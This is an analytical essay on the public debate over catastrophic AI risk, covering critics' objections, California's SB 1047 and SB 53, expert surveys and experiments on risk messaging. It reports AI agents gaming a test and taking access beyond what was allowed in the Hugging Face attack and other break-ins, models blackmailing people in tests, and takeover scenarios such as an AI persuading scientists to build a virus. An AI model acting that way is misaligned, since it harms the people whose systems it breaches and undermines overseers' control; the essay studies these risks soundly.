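In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He posted that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Broadcasters and politicians reacted with alarm, while others replied that nobody should take such talk seriously. Few of these critics discussed Turner's theorem or Carlsmith's six steps. They objected more generally that the claim is science fiction, that nothing could refute it, that its probabilities are worthless, or that it benefits the companies that make it.

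### Science fiction and missing steps

Some public dismissals of AI risk are only ridicule. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* calls the extinction claims laughable and promises readers that autocorrect will not exterminate them. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reports that Coxon himself said the development of AI doesn't look that different from "Terminator". A resemblance to fiction is weak evidence for or against a prediction, since novelists imagined trips to the Moon before engineers managed one but also imagined time machines, which nobody has built.

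A more serious critic asks how software would get from a computer to 8.3 billion deaths. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, raises this question in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares making a lethal virus to building with Lego without instructions, since the sequence, temperature and order of the steps all have to be right. Designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, he adds, but attacks are rare because laws and police control the supply chains. He tolerates "handwaving" about superintelligence in casual conversation, but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, makes a similar point about nuclear facilities, which have no connection to the public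 internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. (It did enter, though, because somebody carried the drive in.)

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI system could get past such barriers by tricking people. Scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a more capable system with bad intentions might persuade one of them to make a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the details don't matter, because an AI far more capable than humans would find methods that nobody has thought of. His argument has some merit, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner can be sure because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, whereas AI systems have no record of defeating humanity.

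Xing's objection is also stronger against extinction than against lesser catastrophes. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), by a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues that "a little math" shows how hard extinction would be to cause. For example, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 830,000 people alive. This is a good reply to Soares, who speaks of "the last human drawing the last breath", but it doesn't address worries about mass death.

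The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted scenarios of AI catastrophe in print since 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the ending of AI 2027 in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors. He then remarks that 2027, the year the authors considered most likely, is about six weeks away. This is slightly unfair, because the passage he quotes dates the killing to mid-2030, and the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the breakthrough in AI.

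His argument about intelligence is better. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase without limit. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, an AI could not develop a working virus by reasoning alone. It would need laboratory work, which is slow and might attract attention.

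Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of AI 2027, had challenged Pinker to a public debate, which Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however philosophers define the word. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans, because size has several dimensions and things can be tall but thin. He lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, each followed by a better model.

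These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust Pinker's sense of what AI will be unable to do. But the second half of his argument still holds, because even a system that is better at everything has to run experiments. How much protection this requirement offers depends on how quickly an AI system could run them or persuade people to run them for it.

### Whether anything could refute the claim

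Khlaaf told the same reporter, "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Some of the claims she was responding to are indeed impossible to refute. Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and everyone's survival would not show that it couldn't have. Larsen says that superintelligence will arrive "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it", so if it doesn't arrive, he can say that such steps stopped it.

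*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) develops the objection in detail against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay's three authors run an AI company called Mechanize, so they have an obvious interest in the matter, and they begin by mentioning that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. The book argues that present training methods will give AI systems strange goals of their own, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors ask what this theory predicts about the weaker systems that already exist, since they agree it would be unreasonable to demand to see a superintelligence kill people first. They argue that if the theory's defenders explain friendly behavior as role-playing and unfriendly behavior as a glimpse of the real goals, no observation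 could count against it. The same reasoning would let someone suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

Soares and Yudkowsky do offer some evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is human, since Hitler was a person, and so it supports a theory of "human drives" over one of alien drives. But humans have lied, cheated, blackmailed and killed in almost every way available to them. A theory of human drives is therefore not very reassuring, and it has the same fault Barnett and colleagues complain of, because it could explain almost any bad behavior by an AI.

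The Hugging Face attack, which came eight months after the essay, shows how hard it is to separate the two theories. Soares and Yudkowsky can point to agents that did harm nobody had asked for. Barnett and colleagues can point out that they had named reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task, as one of the plausible risks of AI, and that the agents were doing this. Observing what agents do after they have secured the score would help more. Giving up their stolen access would suggest that they had used it only for the test, while continuing to collect access would be harder to explain as reward hacking.

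The underlying disagreement is about whether weak AI systems show how strong ones will behave. Soares and Yudkowsky think there is a sharp gap between an AI too weak to resist correction and one strong enough to win, so engineers get only one attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect engineers to find and fix problems during that period, as they did with cars and planes. If the middle period is long, researchers can test the theory of strange goals during it, so calling the theory unfalsifiable is premature. If there is a sharp gap, the theory may be true and still make few predictions that anyone could check in time.

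Astronomers estimate the risk of extinction from a giant asteroid, even though no one would be left to confirm the prediction. They check the parts of the argument separately, by counting craters and tracking orbits. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the likelihood of extinction is unverifiable because no one would survive to confirm it, but the asteroid example shows that parts of such a prediction can still be checked. Researchers on AI risk have begun to check their argument in this way too, but they have no record of past events comparable to the craters.

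### Unreliable probabilities

Astronomers can reliably estimate the probability of an asteroid impact. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can do the same for human extinction by AI. Forecasters can derive a probability from the frequency of similar events, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do. Extinction by AI has no precedent and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment. A good record can justify trusting a forecaster's judgment, but forecasters earn such records on more frequent events, such as elections and wars, where their accuracy can be tested.

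The published estimates give this argument plenty of support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and, on another occasion, at one in three.

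Even estimates that look close may describe very different risks. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while Carlsmith's original 5% covered the 49 years to 2070. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's figure works out at about 1% a year and Carlsmith's at about 0.1%. Hubinger was also talking about the death of every human, whereas Carlsmith included a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

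Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different reason for avoiding a single figure. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports his complaint that a percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. He has a point. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to regulate AI well or badly, and puts the risk at 2% if they do it well and 18% if they do it badly. Her overall estimate is 10%. A second forecaster whose two figures are 9% and 11% also says 10%. A legislator who hears only "10%" would not know that the first forecaster thinks good regulation would remove 16 percentage points of risk, while the second thinks it would remove two.

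The unreliability of these estimates doesn't support the skeptics either, since LeCun's zero has no better foundation than Yampolskiy's 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. This works well for measures with few drawbacks, such as reporting accidents, but not for drastic ones such as halting the training of new models, which might be foolish if the risk is tiny and essential if it is large. Excluding such a halt, as their rule would, is itself a judgment about the risk.

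### Whose interests the warnings serve

Tobacco companies resisted regulation by saying that more research was needed. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI companies have found a new way to fight regulation. In Kayser-Bril's account, they advertise a danger so large and distant that discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look minor, and they present themselves as the only people who can control it. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a pause in building new language models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. In the same speech she praised voluntary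 rules drawn up by American companies.

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the AI industry has shaped the whole debate. In his view, journalists assume the people who make AI must know best, so critics from other fields get little attention. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and worries that rules built around "a future fantasy" will ignore the power companies already have. A writer in Defector suspects the companies want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it without asking whether anyone should.

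Kayser-Bril's case rests mainly on timing. He admits that the executives probably didn't agree on the strategy at a secret meeting, and he cites no internal documents like those from the tobacco companies. The timing can also be interpreted differently. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, placed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models because legislators had come to worry about large-scale risks. Concern about these risks therefore led to more regulation of those companies, whereas the strategy he alleges was meant to help them escape it.

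Many of those who issue the warnings also gain little from them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, but if it is true, company leaders are understating their concern in public, which is the opposite of what Kayser-Bril describes.

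In 2018 Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggested that companies might one day protect their profits by promoting doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thought such a campaign could work even better than the tobacco companies' did. The people who best understand the technology also build it, as if tobacco farmers had done the research on lung cancer. Some of the companies also run search engines and social networks, which give them unusual power over what the public reads. And the uncertainty about superintelligence would be hard to resolve, since a full test might be fatal. But Baum thought companies might instead voice concern in order to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature.

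At the time he found only hints of manufactured doubt. Some academics played down talk of superintelligence, perhaps because earlier hype had led their field to lose funding. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed skepticism, but nobody was running advertising campaigns. Of 45 projects that aimed at human-level AI, only two dismissed the risks.

Since then, open opposition to AI regulation has become easy to document. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, wrote in an essay that fears of AI killing humanity were unscientific and asked what would falsify them. Two years later his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules. TechCentral.ie quotes Reuters as reporting in 2026 that the largest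 AI companies want less regulation around the world, or want to help write it. It also reports that Anthropic, despite its warnings, refused to give its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the tobacco companies. Andreessen argued under his own name, and no document has been found in which he or anyone else admits to believing in the danger while paying to deny it. Most of the AI companies' files are still private, so such a document may exist. On the present evidence, these companies have voiced both alarm and doubt, and many have opposed binding rules in either case.

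### The demand for evidence in California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes heavy opposition from across the technology industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which counts against the theory that talk of catastrophe serves the large companies.

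Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wrote that any such law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". His main complaint was that the bill selected models by how much money and computing power went into them. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while a large one might do only harmless tasks.

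Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected the suggestion that it had no basis in evidence. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" crafted the bill. That is an appeal to expertise and doesn't identify the evidence.

Newsom's phrase "empirical evidence" could mean evidence that AI might cause a catastrophe, which he seemed to accept, or evidence that computing power identifies the dangerous models. The second is a fair thing to ask of a law that depends on computing power, and researchers could look for it without waiting for a disaster. His letter is less persuasive where it praises measures against "demonstrable" and "specific, known" risks, because nobody can demonstrate the worst risks safely. The letter also complicates Stilgoe's worry about distraction, because Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills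 on known AI risks in the previous 30 days, while the bill about catastrophe failed.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had criticized SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took a broader view of evidence than the word "demonstrable" suggests. *California Reframes AI Regulations* summarizes it as saying that lawmakers should consider simulations and historical experience as well as technical tests. Using many sources would make it harder for interested parties to misrepresent the data, as the oil and tobacco industries did. In *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, the law firm Fisher Phillips also draws attention to the histories of tobacco, climate change and internet security, which suggest that the chance to make policy early doesn't last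 long.

The comparison with tobacco fits one part of the AI problem. Cigarette companies knew things the public did not, and AI companies have test results and accident records that outsiders can't see. A law can force them to disclose these, which would reveal early signs of trouble. But disclosure would not settle the main question, whether a superintelligence would kill people, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so no company has that evidence.

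In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can become a way to delay regulation. They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided because companies decide what to release and researchers find it easier to study harms that are familiar and simple to measure. A rule of "no regulation without evidence" therefore favors inaction on the harms that nobody has been able to study. They propose that the first regulations should produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

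The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 1047 is an example of the first risk if Newsom was right about computing power.

California eventually did roughly what Casper and his colleagues recommend. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The demand for evidence therefore delayed a law by a year and led the state to require disclosure instead of safeguards. Whether that was a good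 outcome depends partly on what the reports reveal and whether anyone acts on them.

### What surveys of AI experts measure

A politician who can't judge the evidence may want to know how many experts are worried. Field surveyed 111 people in AI and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, because the two figures add up to 120%.

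They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. One can think that a danger deserves attention and also that some people exaggerate it. The survey also never said what "catastrophic" meant, although it carefully defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. One respondent may have imagined a long power cut and another the end of humanity. The 77% therefore can't be quoted as the share of experts who fear extinction. On more specific questions, opinion was divided:

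| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% |

The survey answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to resist being switched off. The second group knew more about the theory of AI safety. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help, but the survey can't show that learning them makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about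 the subject.

It is also unclear how well known these concepts are. Field writes that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Turner's theorem, but a table in the same paper shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. The 77% who agreed are therefore about 85 people, or 8% of those invited, and the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship to which Field also belonged. On average, they rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, but the printed averages for safety researchers are all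 multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Grace and colleagues did ask directly about outcomes as bad as extinction in their larger survey. The blog post *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that the average answer was between 15 and 20%, well above the median of 5 to 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. A campaigner who wants to alarm people can quote the average and a skeptic can quote the median without either misreporting the survey.

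Both surveys were done before the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show what researchers think now. But they rule out two public claims, that only a few eccentrics worry about catastrophe and that researchers have anything like the 97% agreement found among climate scientists.

### "AI risk deniers"

A week after Coxon's resignation made the news, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which compares that summer's incidents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can expect more. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and uploaded packages to RubyGems, a library of software code. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its agents, and Meta disclosed one.

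Someone who insisted that none of these incidents had happened could fairly be called a denier, because the incidents are well documented and the companies have admitted most of them. But the word would also cover someone who accepts every incident and doubts that AI will kill everyone, a forecast on which experts disagree.

Richard Stevens, a lawyer, makes a general objection to the label "denialist" in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He defines denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts, evidence or consensus, so it would be denialism to say that AI systems never improve. He argues that calling ordinary critics denialists lets their opponents avoid answering them. He was replying to an article about people who belittle AI's progress, but his argument applies more strongly to AI's dangers, about which much less is established. Stevens is a fellow of the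 Discovery Institute, the best-known promoter of intelligent design, and has an interest in making "denialist" sound like an empty insult, but he is right that the word presupposes something established to deny.

The label can also damage reputations, a penalty that Baum once recommended for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. He proposed it in a second 2018 paper, which he summarizes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*. He also suggested legal requirements like those that courts imposed on the tobacco industry, as well as inoculation against misinformation and messages about expert consensus. Baum recognized that false beliefs could be disastrous whether they led people to build a dangerous superintelligence or kept them from building a beneficial one. But his penalties require someone to decide which statements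 are misinformation. A court could do this for cigarettes because the link to cancer was beyond reasonable doubt. If the same penalties had applied to AI in 2018, they might have punished anyone who was wrong about a question that nobody could yet answer.

Skeptics also use labels. "Doomer" suggests that the person being described has a gloomy temperament, and Barnett and colleagues compare the methods of Soares and Yudkowsky to theology, though they add that dismissing the two men simply as religious leaders would be unfair. Readers can't learn from such labels which claim is mistaken. Alexander called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable", which will persuade few of Pinker's admirers, but he also listed failed predictions, which readers can check.

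## Tests of messages about catastrophic AI risk

Stilgoe and other critics worry that stories of AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms AI already causes, while campaigners hope the same stories will move people to act. Universities, advocacy groups and a message-testing firm have looked for evidence of these effects. Some randomly assigned people to different messages, which is the most reliable way to measure a message's effect. Others questioned one audience before and after presenting an argument, asked people to choose the message they found most compelling, or ran focus groups.

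### Catastrophe stories and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' worry in three randomized online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. The two University of Zurich political scientists showed some participants five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so they would sound alike.

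The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such stories distract people, they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 |
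| | Third | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 |
| | Third | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 |
| | Third | +0.11 |

Only the first of these changes was clearly significant after a correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore a little stronger than their results support, but on this evidence a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less worried about biased software or deepfakes.

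*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, notes that participants could rate both dangers as high as they liked, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The review treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

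Oddly, when Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, participants rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones. The ten-point scale may have left too little room at the top, or many participants may not have pictured anything as bad as everyone dying.

### Fear, hope and individual victims

A master's student at Oxford, funded by Lightspeed Grants, tested whether the tone of a warning matters. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One discussed only the dangers, one emphasized promising work on reducing them, and one moved from fear to hope.

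The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. After reading it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group (about 27 people against 6, if the four groups were equal in size). The fearful article also led to the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between their effects were small enough to be due to chance.

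Readers found the fearful article less credible, yet it alarmed them more, much like the persuasive message about nuclear power. The fearful article left out the efforts to reduce the risk, and there was only one article for each tone, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from emotion and how much from content. The student also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

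Stories about individuals seem to alarm people more than statistics do. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI risk, such as facial recognition errors, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another about the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story increased concern, and that the versions with a victim increased it more because readers found them more vivid. (A caption in the write-up reverses this last finding, apparently by mistake.) The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only one based on a hypothetical future event instead of a real news report.

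The only consensus experiments in this group concern the benefits of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the gateway belief model in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, and higher estimates were associated with more favorable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. The effect on support was indirect, and the later steps in the model are open to the same doubts as in the climate studies. Neither experiment shows that a consensus message would make anyone believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

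### Choosing among messages

The study that campaigners are most likely to quote is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. It reports that messages about existential risk performed worst and those about jobs and children performed best, but it did not test whether the messages changed minds.

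"Performed" here refers only to how messages ranked against each other. Each respondent saw four randomly drawn messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. They did this 15 times, so an average message came up three or four times per person. Nobody assigned respondents to separate groups or measured their beliefs. Choosing between messages is a good way to rank them, but it doesn't show whether any of them would lead people to act. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages or none of them would have led people to contact their representatives.

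In the detailed results, messages about existential risk ranked second-worst in some demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they did worst in every group according to the paper's summary. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers outside their experience. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI. They also report that public interest in AI surged after news stories about teenagers' suicides, which counts against the first explanation because those stories are reminders of death too. The third explanation fits the surge better, because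 any parent can imagine losing a child.

Respondents may also have chosen the messages they already agreed with. A message that repeats a common worry will be chosen in a test like this one even if nobody learns anything from it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, found that 61% expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years and 58% expected it to harm employment.

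Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilizing the public to demand regulation. The authors say that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, but they found such warnings to be the least popular of the messages they tested, so their interest in mobilizing the public doesn't obviously favor the result.

### Before and after an argument

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares themselves wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which analyzes the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and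 after it.

For the main question, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to hinder them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged.

| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
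|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated a similar risk without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5%. The event also had no comparison group, and after hearing a speaker argue for an hour, people may raise their answers because they know what he hopes to see. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure.

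They are less cautious about confidence, which also rose, most of all among newcomers, and which they consider a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But any effective speech would have the same result, whether or not its argument was sound. Newcomers may have moved furthest because they had the most to learn, or because they were the least able to notice weak points. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so their answers don't help to decide between these explanations. The paper's likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 is strong evidence that more people moved up than down, but not that they were right to.

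Counterarguments had a very different effect in a more informal AI Impacts study, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments in numbered steps. One is that people who agree on what is good today might want very different things if AI gave them much more power, and that some of those things could be catastrophic for everyone else. The listed counterarguments are that human values may be similar after all, and that the same reasoning would apply to anything that empowers people. After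 reading material of this kind, 21 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same.

Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose 1.3 points. The researchers did not randomly assign people to rounds. The first round was small, but a split at least as lopsided as its 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 tries if participants were equally likely to move either way.

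The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, and it moved up. One difference is that Soares was there to answer Kestin's points, while nobody answered the ones in the poll. A reader of the poll results suggested adding a response to each counterargument, but suspected this might reverse the direction again. If so, the results of such tests would depend a good deal on which side's argument comes last.

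The poll also included a decoy that Grace and Young introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Either many of them were not reading closely or "compelling" is a poor thing to ask about, and this is another reason to be cautious about studies that rank messages by how compelling people find them.

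Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion, which said that experts give a substantial probability to human extinction, for example 5%, did worst at raising estimates. But the median participant had started at 11%, so, as another reader pointed out, the experts' figure may have pulled people down toward it, which would be a sensible reaction. With only about 45 readers for each argument, the order could easily be different in another poll.

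### Executives and the Hugging Face attack in focus groups

Campaigners often quote AI executives, hoping that people will believe warnings from those who build the technology. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used a dial to react continuously to a script. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the warnings as fairly convincing to liberals and unconvincing to conservatives.

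For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". People who had dismissed warnings of future dangers as scaremongering now found those dangers plausible.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were thinking the same thing. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that scored better, that AI is dehumanizing. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, how large the effect was or who paid for the work. The result is a hunch worth testing in a randomized experiment where half the participants hear the executives and half hear about the attack, with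 the rest of the script unchanged.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI. It judged many of the script's arguments weak because participants didn't believe the promises about health, food and the economy. But the firm doesn't say that the script was written by someone who holds those views, and such a person might have written a more convincing one.

The groups supported six specific policies, such as mandatory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred particular measures to "more regulation". If the wider public responds the same way, a campaign for such measures may not need to convince people that AI could cause human extinction.

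### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists, though scientists might seem better messengers than executives. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents rated scientists from 1 to 5, 5 being the most favorable.

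| | Climate scientists (2023) | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences (a low score means more concern) | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |

The ratings of climate and AI scientists come from different dates and largely different people. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), half the sample rated climate scientists in November 2023, and the other half rated AI scientists in February 2024. But the gap in trust is large, and the ratings of AI scientists barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

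Liberals and conservatives differ much less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of climate scientists. On the overall scale, they were 1.32 points apart on climate scientists and 0.28 on AI scientists in 2025. Most people in both parties now want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little.

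Low trust in AI scientists does not necessarily lead people to dismiss warnings about AI. Someone who distrusts the people building a technology may be more inclined to think it dangerous. Respondents rated AI scientists worst on unintended consequences, a concern close to that of people who warn of catastrophe. The surveys did not ask whether respondents believed the warnings, and "AI scientists" includes both Hinton, who issues them, and LeCun, who rejects them.

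### Persuading people and informing them

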